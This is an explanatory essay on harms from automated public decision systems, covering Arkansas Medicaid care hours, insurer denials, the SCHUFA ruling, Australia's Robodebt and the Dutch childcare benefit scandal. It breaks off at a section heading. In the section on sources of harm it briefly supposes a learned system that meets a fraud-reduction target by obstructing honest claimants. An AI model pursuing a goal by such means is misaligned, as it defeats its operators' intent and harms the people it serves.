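# Harms to human populations caused by AI systems that control social and political decisions

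## What it means for an AI system to control a public decision, and which harms count

Government agencies, health insurers and banks use software to decide who receives a benefit, how many days of nursing care to pay for, and whether to approve a loan. Some of this software is artificial intelligence in the current sense, a model that learned its behaviour from data. Much of it uses formulas that people wrote years ago. Both kinds apply one rule to everyone they cover, so a fault in the rule, or in the policy behind it, can hurt thousands of people in the same way at the same time.

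Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and a heart condition, was subject to such a rule in Arkansas. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for someone to help her wash, dress and eat for 40 hours a week. In 2016 the state cut this to 19 hours, a figure calculated by a computer formula. The state's nurses had set people's hours by professional judgement for about seventeen years, but they had no discretion to change the formula's result. According to the Supreme Court of Arkansas in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), Jones testified that she had to stay in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated, and that she went without food because she could not prepare her own meals.

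### Automated decision systems, old and new

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people, or settles it in practice, using either fixed rules or a model learned from data. The Arkansas formula used fixed rules to sort each person into one of 23 tiers based on their answers to a 286-question assessment. The state's Department of Human Services had assigned each tier a number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81.

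The Canadian government sets nearly the same boundary. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems from rule-based programs to neural networks, including those that only give a score or a summary to the officer who makes the final decision. It excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion is sensible for a department working out which projects need an impact assessment, but it makes the scope too narrow for a study of harm, because a calculation alone was enough to create false welfare debts in Australia. A government program there spread people's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year, so it counted money they had earned at other times against the fortnights in which they had claimed benefits.

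Cases in which older, fixed rules caused harm are good evidence about the scale and rigidity of AI decisions, because much of the damage in both comes from removing the judgement of the person handling the case. When a nurse misjudges a patient, the mistake affects only her own patients, and a colleague may well err in the other direction. A formula repeats its mistake in every similar case, and the nurse who can see that the answer is absurd has no authority to overrule it. A learned model removes her judgement just as thoroughly. The older cases are poor evidence about unforeseen behaviour, though, because anyone with the code can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do, whereas nobody wrote the inner workings of a learned model, and its behaviour can surprise the people who trained it.

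### Five degrees of control

Control of a decision is the degree to which a system's output determines the outcome. A system with little control only advises. Since December 2021, for example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a tool called Automated Decision Support to gather veterans' records and summarise the medical evidence before staff rule on a disability claim. The tool can still affect the ruling, since staff can hardly weigh a document that it missed. In KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, reporters from an Arizona State University newsroom report that the department's own count of errors in collecting evidence rose from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026 as use of the tool spread. The department denies that the tool causes errors, and the correlation doesn't prove that it does,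 but some employees have complained to Congress that the tool routinely fails to extract key details.

A system sets a default when people may depart from its output but face consequences for doing so. nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a critic of the industry, reports from the subsidiary's internal documents that staff had a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days and risked discipline if they missed it. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so staff had little real say in how long a patient stayed.

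Michigan's Medicaid eligibility system makes decisions that people can appeal. *I just wanted to give up* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes how it denied coverage in 2025 to Marie Noon, who has a rare disease and was eligible. The state took months to reverse the denial, and Noon, a former bank manager who is at ease with computers, wanted to give up several times. Meanwhile, she paid hundreds of dollars for her daily medicines, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. The attorney who helped her traced the denial to an IT error, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*.

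A right of appeal protects only the people who use it, and few do. In 2023 the private insurers that run Medicare plans for older Americans denied 3.2 million requests for care. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so their success rate can't be applied to all the denials. But even a much lower error rate among the roughly 2.8 million unchallenged denials would mean that many people went without care their plans owed them.

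An override is a person's power to replace a system's result with their own judgement. The system used in Australia's home-care programme for older people decides without one. Social Mag reports in *Aide à domicile* that an assessor interviews the applicant, but two algorithms set the level of funding and the priority, and the assessor may not change either, even when she finds the result clinically inappropriate. The Arkansas nurses were in the same position. With an override, the official who has just met the patient can correct a mistake immediately, before it does harm, and the patient doesn't have to be well enough to appeal.

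Arkansas officials at least chose how many hours went with each tier. At the far end of the scale, the system sets the rules itself. The Government of Canada gives the mild example of software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. Fraud detection is a more serious example. An agency trains a model on its past enforcement records, and the model derives its own criteria for identifying suspects. O'Sullivan (2026) points out in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that agencies have historically watched poor and minority households more closely than others, so the records over-represent them, and the model treats that over-representation as a sign of risk. No official has to write down or defend the resulting rule. Researchers have gone further in experiments and let AI systems set rules for whole groups.

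### Why a human signature does not settle who decides

An organisation chart is a poor guide to where a system sits on this scale. The clearest legal treatment of the problem concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with scores estimating how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked what lay behind this information, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its partners made the contractual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court.

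Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation does not define "decision", and in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They therefore treated the score itself as the decision where a lender draws strongly on it.

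The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't have that information. The Court's reading places the burden on the scorer. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with proper safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented, and the safeguards include a right to human intervention and a right to challenge the result. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law supplied a valid exception. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the first in which the Court had interpreted the article.

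The judgment is useful because it tests control by what happens to the outcome when the output changes, rather than by who signs the decision. The weakness of this test is that a conscientious loan officer with a very accurate score would also follow it in almost all cases, and it would be odd to say that she had decided nothing. She differs from someone who merely approves the output in what she could do in the remaining cases, which depends on whether she has information of her own, time to look at it, and permission to disagree without being punished. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not need to say how much review inside the bank would be enough, but the question is still important because organisations that run such systems usually reply that "a human makes the final decision".

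### The kinds of harm

Lost money and lost care are the easiest harms to see. Noon faced pharmacy bills, and Jones lost 21 hours of care a week. KFF Health News cites federal auditors who found that errors in eligibility software had caused about 100,000 eligible people in Texas to lose Medicaid coverage. Losing care can also lead to injury. The seven people who sued in Arkansas swore to missed treatments, a higher risk of falling, and worsening illness. For someone frail enough, these harms can be fatal. Liberty is at stake when police or border officers stop or detain a person because of a facial-recognition match or a risk score.

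Unequal treatment is a harm even where each person's loss is modest. In a common example, an employer that cannot measure ability directly uses hiring software to look for applicants who resemble its current top performers. Resemblance is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. If the current staff are all alike, the model will mark down everyone with a different background. O'Sullivan notes that it needs no data on race or disability to do so, because postcodes and gaps in employment carry much of the same information.

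The remaining harms concern people's standing towards those who govern them. One is that people lose the power to contest decisions. OQ could not check a calculation whose weights were secret. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought the state of Arkansas over the programme, reports that a later system there found 30% of the programme's recipients ineligible for any care, and that many of them lost their care before they had a chance to appeal.

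The other is the loss of collective self-government. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a new rule and take comments before adopting it. The department's 2015 notice described merging two programmes and raising a pay rate by 31 cents per quarter-hour; the formula itself was in a 242-page packet. That December a letter told beneficiaries that the programme was changing its name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". The public can't object to a transfer of power from nurses to a formula if nobody has told them about it. This case fits O'Sullivan's general charge that such systems "launder political decisions through technical processes".

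### Harming and wronging

To harm someone is to leave them worse off than some baseline used for comparison, while to wrong them is to violate one of their rights, which can happen even when they lose nothing. According to the plaintiffs' brief in Arkansas, which used the department's data up to May 2016, hours fell under the formula for 47% of beneficiaries and rose for 43%. Those whose hours rose were better off, but they had the same right to proper notice as Jones, and the department violated it in their case too. Conversely, someone whose old allowance far exceeded his needs might lose hours under a fair and properly adopted rule and have no grievance.

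The court in this case acted on a procedural wrong rather than on the harm to recipients, and an agency can correct such a wrong without restoring any hours of care. In May 2018 a county judge ordered the state to stop using the formula, which set hours for about 8,000 people, because the state had given inadequate public notice (Associated Press, 2018). The department then issued a new rule, and the judge lifted his order, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas records in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

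Whether Jones suffered harm depends on the baseline, and there are at least three candidates. The first is a programme with no approved way of allotting hours, which therefore allots none. Against that baseline, Jones gained 19 hours a week from the formula. The federal government came fairly close to assuming this baseline. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that an "objective tool" would allocate the hours, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes an email in which one of them told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to do so. The second baseline is the human official who had assessed Jones before, and against that she lost 21 hours. The third is the best available system, and nobody can say how many hours it would have given her. If a well-made formula would have given her 30 hours, she lost 11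 under the actual one. If it would also have given her 19, the software did her no harm by this standard, and her complaint would be about the budget.

When a system replaces officials, the officials' record seems the best place to start, because it is the only one of the three that anyone has observed. But it doesn't measure what people deserved. The nurses may have been too generous to some and too strict with others, which is consistent with 43% of people gaining hours under the formula. And where the law no longer lets officials decide, as in Arkansas, part of the blame for the difference belongs to the law rather than the software.

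### Adding up small losses

Population harm is harm that one decision rule causes to a large group. It may be severe for each person, or small for each person but large in total. Suppose the Arkansas formula had cut one hour of care a week from each of its about 8,000 beneficiaries. Hardly anyone would have gone to court, but the state would have withdrawn about 8,000 hours of care a week, the work of 200 full-time carers, and no individual complaint would have revealed the total loss.

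Adding up harms, however, can treat very different outcomes as equal. Measured in hours, 8,000 people losing one each is the same as 381 people losing 21 each, as Jones did, and few would call those equally bad. This is partly because hours are the wrong unit. A person may miss an outing because of the first lost hour and a meal because of the twenty-first, so a better measure would give more weight to the later hours. But some philosophers object to adding harms at all. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a man trapped under electrical equipment at a television station, in great pain, whom rescuers can free only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon holds that they should free him however large the audience is. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, and each viewer's complaint is far smaller than the trapped man's.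 On this view, an agency could not excuse what happened to Jones by pointing to a slightly shorter queue for everyone else.

The objection is much less convincing when there is no large loss on the other side. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers, each of whom adds to the pain of a thousand victims an amount too small for any victim to notice. If unnoticeable amounts count for nothing, no torturer has made anything worse, yet the victims are in agony. On a middle view, small losses can add up to outweigh other small losses, but never a loss of a different order. The 8,000 hours would then weigh heavily against the modest cost to taxpayers of repairing the formula, but would not outweigh one person's death. Which view is right also affects how such harms compare with other risks. In practice, a small average loss often includes large losses to a few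 people. If losing an hour gives each of 8,000 frail people a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fall, about eight of them will have one.

### Three sources of harm

An automated decision system can cause harm because it has the wrong rule or the wrong objective, which is the quantity its builders set it to predict or maximise. If Noon's attorney is right, Michigan's software had this kind of fault, because it produced a refusal when the law entitled her to coverage, and correcting the program would stop the harm.

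Correcting the program doesn't help when a system serves a harmful purpose well. O'Sullivan argues that a fraud detector with the same error rate for every ethnic group can still be predatory if the policy behind it is mass surveillance of the poor. Even readers who don't share that view of fraud control can accept that accuracy tests measure how well a system achieves its purpose, not whether that purpose is harmful.

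The Arkansas formula is hard to place between these two. The software sorted people into tiers, state officials fixed the hours for each tier, and federal officials ruled out the nurses. If the tiers lumped together people with very different needs, the rule was wrong. If the tiers were sound but the department assigned too few hours to them, the software correctly applied a harsh policy. The court decided the case on the missing notice, so it did not settle which of these happened. Theories differ on how to divide the responsibility.

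The third source is a system that pursues something its operators did not intend. Fixed rules can have surprising results, but they only do what somebody wrote, whereas a learned system can find its own way to meet a target. For example, an agency might ask a learned system to reduce fraudulent payments, and the system might do so by making claims so slow and confusing that honest people give up. This could be called a badly chosen objective, but it belongs under this third heading if a sensible reading of the instruction ruled out that method. None of the benefit, credit and care systems described above is known to have behaved this way. The evidence that AI systems might do so comes mostly from experiments with language models (AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions) and from arguments about what more capable systems would do.

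## Australia's automated welfare debts, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by dividing people's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. The harm came from this rule, which was wrong, and not from any unexpected behaviour in the software. Government lawyers doubted before the scheme began that the law allowed the rule, but the government used it for four years to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commission obtained many thousands of internal documents, which make it possible to trace who knew about the error and when.

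### From a tax record to a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years compared its records with those of the tax office. It treated a mismatch between what an employer reported and what a recipient had declared only as a reason to look more closely. Each year compliance officers selected the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 in all. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. The department could raise a debt only after these steps. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces this account from the Royal Commission's overview.

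Under Robodebt, a mismatch between two records of a person's income could become a debt without anyone confirming it. The system compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person demanding an explanation online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the pay evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. Employers only had to specify the financial year, so that period was often all 26 fortnights. The system counted an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit. The total became a debt, often with a 10% penalty added.

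The department then deducted the money from people's current benefits or, if they no longer received any, required them to agree to repayments. It referred those who did not respond to debt collectors and could seize their tax refunds.

The department removed the human check in two stages. In 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff still handled the cases, but could raise a debt from the employer's figure alone if the recipient did not respond. In July 2016 it began a limited release of the online platform, and in September it rolled the platform out fully, aiming to keep its staff out of most cases.

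Australian law set benefits by what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had no income, whatever they earned at other times. For example, a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, truthfully declaring no income. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight, leaves benefits, and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her employer reports A$26,000. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights wrongly assigns her A$1,000 in each, including those in which she earned nothing.

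Suppose that recipients may earn A$104 a fortnight freely, then lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar up to A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. (These rates are illustrative, as is the assumption that her benefit was large enough to cover the loss.) An income of A$1,000 would then cost her:

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$6,793.80, and the penalty would raise it to A$7,473.18. She owes nothing.

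Every figure in this calculation was correct. The mistake was using yearly income to estimate fortnightly income, which works for people with steady pay but fails for people who move in and out of work. Averaging was also a poor way to catch people who did owe money, because it could understate their debts. If the woman had secretly earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit and nothing for the rest of the year, her average would have been A$500, and the system would have claimed back only A$222.60 a fortnight instead of A$522.60.

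People who replied to the letter could still receive a debt based on averaging. Someone in her position who logged on would have seen her employer's name and a total of A$26,000, both accurate. If she confirmed them, the system would average the total and bill her for the debt without warning her first. Many others never replied. The department was using old postal addresses and online accounts that people no longer checked, and only about 40% of recipients in the 2015 pilots had made contact. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

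### What it cost people

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any that were still unpaid. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These sums probably overlap, because The Independent gives a nearly identical figure, A$1.76 billion, as the total for refunds and cancelled debts.

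Recipients started a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to begin. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government agreed not to pursue invalid debts and to pay certain group members A$112 million in interest, a sum that included legal costs.

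Gordon Legal, the law firm acting for the recipients, appealed against the settlement in September 2024. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* attributes the appeal to new evidence from the Royal Commission. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the money was compensation for the harms of an "illegal and immoral" scheme and would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the total, including legal and administrative costs, at A$548.5 million and gave people until 6 March 2026 to register or lose their claim. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

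News reports usually give the total redress as A$2.4 billion, most of which is money the government had no right to. The two settlements come to A$587 million before additional costs. Shared equally among 440,000 people, the second settlement would give each person about A$1,080 in compensation.

In 2017, Centrelink, the benefits agency, took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Other people first heard of their debt from a collector. Some paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to prove that they didn't owe it. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals" and had traumatised them on the mere chance that they owed something.

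TRT World reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides caused by the scheme. This figure counts only deaths that came to the inquiry's attention. The total is hard to establish because somebody has to connect a death with a debt notice before anyone can count it, and a suicide rarely has only one cause. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, reports the Commission's finding that the departments may have reviewed particular cases in response to individual deaths, but never carried out a substantive review of the scheme. Alan Tudge, a minister at the time, knew of two deaths that might be related and did not order one.

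### The legal advice that officials held

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefit policy, advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

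In February 2015 officials raised the legal concern with ministers in a briefing paper that listed legislative change as necessary. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the changes. But by 3 March, officials had written in the proposal for Cabinet that the measure needed no legislation. They also left out averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

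Changing the law would have required Parliament to rewrite retrospectively the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. The timing also counts against an innocent explanation. The forecast number of reviews was still exactly 866,857, and expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped between the two forecasts.

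In a draft opinion sent to the Department of Social Services in August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz also concluded that averaging employers' figures to determine entitlement was not permissible. The department did not act on the draft or have it finalised, and the scheme ran for another fifteen months.

### Why the error lasted

By May 2015 the government had budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package in which Robodebt was the largest part. It forecast A$1.1 billion from the first 866,857 mismatches, or about A$1,270 each, although a mismatch did not necessarily mean that anyone had been overpaid, and staff had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so for each year. Ending averaging would have meant giving up most of that money. Ministers instead extended the scheme twice, to cover incomes up to the 2017–18 financial year.

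The error was hard to see because recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. They had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business or were unhelpful, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so it was hard to know what to dispute. A person's failure to disprove a debt was therefore weak evidence that the debt was real. The department nevertheless recorded it as money owed, and its accounts did not distinguish false debts that people could not contest from genuine overpayments.

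Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, and won. Several of its members set debts aside, ruling that an average cannot by itself prove what somebody earned. The Department of Human Services disagreed with these rulings. Under its arrangements with the Department of Social Services, it should have asked that department to consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher tier. Instead, it gathered other evidence of the winner's income and kept averaging everyone else's. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients had little chance of finding out that the argument had worked.

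The department took the same approach when a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019. The government's solicitors advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt using other evidence, found that she owed nothing, and hoped this would end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. Appeals are supposed to expose bad rules as well as correct bad results, but the department could always concede an individual debt and keep using averaging.

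Outside scrutiny also failed, partly because officials gave false information to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government. He began examining the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", with no statute or case to support it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct the figures, but recipients had always been able to do that. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited his report against their critics from then on.

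Averaging ended only when the government faced losing in court. The Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal advice, wrote in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government settled a second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and the Federal Court declared the same. On 19 November a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone, almost five years after its lawyers first pointed out the problem.

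### What happened to those in charge

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal agency that investigates corruption. On 16 April 2024, one of the agency's deputy commissioners decided to take no action on any of them. Complaints led the agency's Inspector to examine this decision. The Inspector found that the agency's Commissioner had engaged in "officer misconduct" through a mistake of law or fact in managing a conflict of interest he had declared over one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided on 10 February 2025 that an investigation was in the public interest.

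A different deputy commissioner ran the investigation, which included 35 days of private hearings. In March 2026 the agency published its findings that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 as they prepared the submission to Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

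The agency found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief counsel; and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at the Department of Social Services. The Royal Commission had been much harsher on Morrison, finding that he took no step to ensure that the departments developed the legal changes he had agreed to, and that his evidence about an established practice of averaging was untrue. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, reads the result as clearing him of misleading Cabinet and showing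 that averaging was a longstanding practice.

Some of this disagreement comes from the two bodies' different tasks. The Royal Commission examined how the scheme came about and went wrong, whereas the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined whether six people had acted corruptly, as its Act defines the word, in specific events of 2015, 2017 and 2018. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Officers had used averaging before 2015, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their earnings, whereas the scheme applied it automatically to people who had not replied.

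The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Criminal courts could not admit key statements from its investigation, and it judged the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal bureaucracy, had finished its own disciplinary investigations in September 2024, with several fines and demotions but no dismissals. Both corruption findings concern people who deceived other people, so neither required a judgment about what the software intended.

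### Policy or automation

Both the policy and the software behind Robodebt were at fault. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if done by hand, and in the manual version of 2015, staff did raise debts from unconfirmed figures. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that the scheme was "not technically an AI system". The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. But the false debt in the worked example would arise even without these faults, because it results from the division the system was built to do.

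The policy explanation correctly identifies the source of the error but omits why officials wanted this particular rule. Applying the law properly required knowing what a person had earned in each fortnight, which the tax data did not show. Staff had to ask the recipient or demand the information from the employer. Averaging needed only figures that the government already held, so most cases could be handled online with little or no work by officials, and the forecast savings depended on this. The policy and the automation were parts of the same plan, and neither would have produced the promised savings without the other.

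The clearest effect of automation was to increase the number of reviews. Compliance teams had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 notices a week. At that rate, 866,857 reviews would have taken 43 weeks instead of 43 years. The government could in principle have hired fifty times as many officers to apply the same bad rule, but their wages would have reduced the savings that justified the scheme.

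The system worked so quickly that the harm spread before anyone corrected it. The last stage of the limited release had involved around 1,000 people, and the department then moved to full operation without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version. By the time newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, in December 2016 and January 2017, the system had already averaged the incomes of tens of thousands of people. An officer working through paper files would have made the same mistake more slowly, and complaints about the first few hundred cases might have reached a manager before the next few thousand letters went out.

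The department also deliberately made it harder for recipients to speak to its staff. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online, and told its officers to direct callers to the website. An officer who spoke to the woman in the example would quickly have learned that she had started work halfway through the year, and under the old procedure could then have asked her employer to confirm it. Under the new system, the department was unlikely to find this out unless she managed to enter it herself.

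Robodebt's averaging rule made the debts false, and automation made them numerous and hard to contest. Before 2015, the department's system was roughly computerised matching without averaging, and a mismatch prompted an officer to investigate. The manual version used averaging without the online platform. It was unfair to the people it reached but could not reach nearly as many. The harm cannot be divided between the two causes by percentage, because their effects multiplied.

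Sun summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The later history of the scheme suggests that having people involved is not enough. The online platform worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, yet averaging continued for years. Before 2015, recipients were protected because an officer's job was to find out what they had really earned.

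The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain in plain language when they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also called for a body to audit such systems and for the publication of important first-tier tribunal decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. Publishing the rules would have been a strong safeguard against Robodebt, because people with irregular work histories could have found the mistake with a calculator. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports the Commission's concern that more complex AI could do even greater damage, partly because the source of a failure would be harder to find.

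## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal and the arithmetic of false accusation

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over clerical mistakes, and made them repay benefits they had already spent on childcare. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Robodebt used a fixed calculation, but the Dutch authority also used a model that learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was biased, and the scandal has become a standard example of algorithmic bias, but the model did not select most of the recognised victims, whose debts came from a very strict application of the law.

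### How the model picked claims to check

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can get back part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for those on low ones. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement after the year ends, which is convenient for parents but also makes fraud easier. In 2013 there was an outcry over a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The same year Toeslagen, then the benefits branch of the tax authority, began ranking claims with software it called the risk classification model.

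The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims and kept adding new ones. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month the software scored each new or changed claim between 0 and 1, giving higher scores to claims that more closely resembled past incorrect ones. Staff gave the regulator two accounts of which claims went to officials. In one, it was the 100 with the highest scores. In the other, it was every claim that scored above 0.8, along with the highest-scoring of the rest.

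An official then decided whether the claim was valid, usually after asking the parent for documents, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. Many warning signs have innocent explanations. A mother might choose a nursery far from home because it is next door to her workplace, but an official who doesn't know that distance raised the score has no reason to ask about it.

The citizenship indicator had two values, Dutch and not Dutch, and people with dual nationality counted as Dutch. Toeslagen's director said that being a non-citizen raised the risk score but was never enough for a high score on its own. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection regulator, found the indicator in records from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Nationality was partly relevant to entitlement, because foreigners could claim only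 if they lived in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so non-citizens got the same points whether or not they lived there lawfully. The regulator concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it racial profiling.

Removing the indicator did not make the model neutral, because another indicator measured how long a person had held their citizen service number. Adults with a recent number have usually come from abroad. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's study of its own files, reports that an earlier analysis had found that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

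### How a small error became a large debt

When the authority suspected fraud, it reclaimed a full year of benefit rather than just the part in doubt. Blokker (2026) calls this approach "all-or-nothing" in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the cost, was enough to trigger this.

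Suppose a nursery charges a poor family €15,000 for a year. The state pays 96% of this, or €14,400, and the family owes the other €600. The mother pays €500 and falls €100 short. A proportionate rule would recalculate her benefit on the €14,900 that the nursery actually received:

0.96 × 14,900 = €14,304

She would repay €96, but under the all-or-nothing rule she repays €14,400, 150 times as much. A rich family with the same childcare bill would have received about €5,000 and could lose no more, so the rule was harshest on the people least able to pay.

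If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments. The mother in the example would have to repay all €14,400 at once because the authority assumed intent or negligence from the size of a debt that its own rule had inflated.

None of this involved a learned model. The authority applied the law strictly until the end of 2019, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October of that year. According to Amnesty International, the authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself through the money it recovered, which gave it a financial incentive to make large claims whether or not the accusations were true.

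### Searches by nationality and the blacklist

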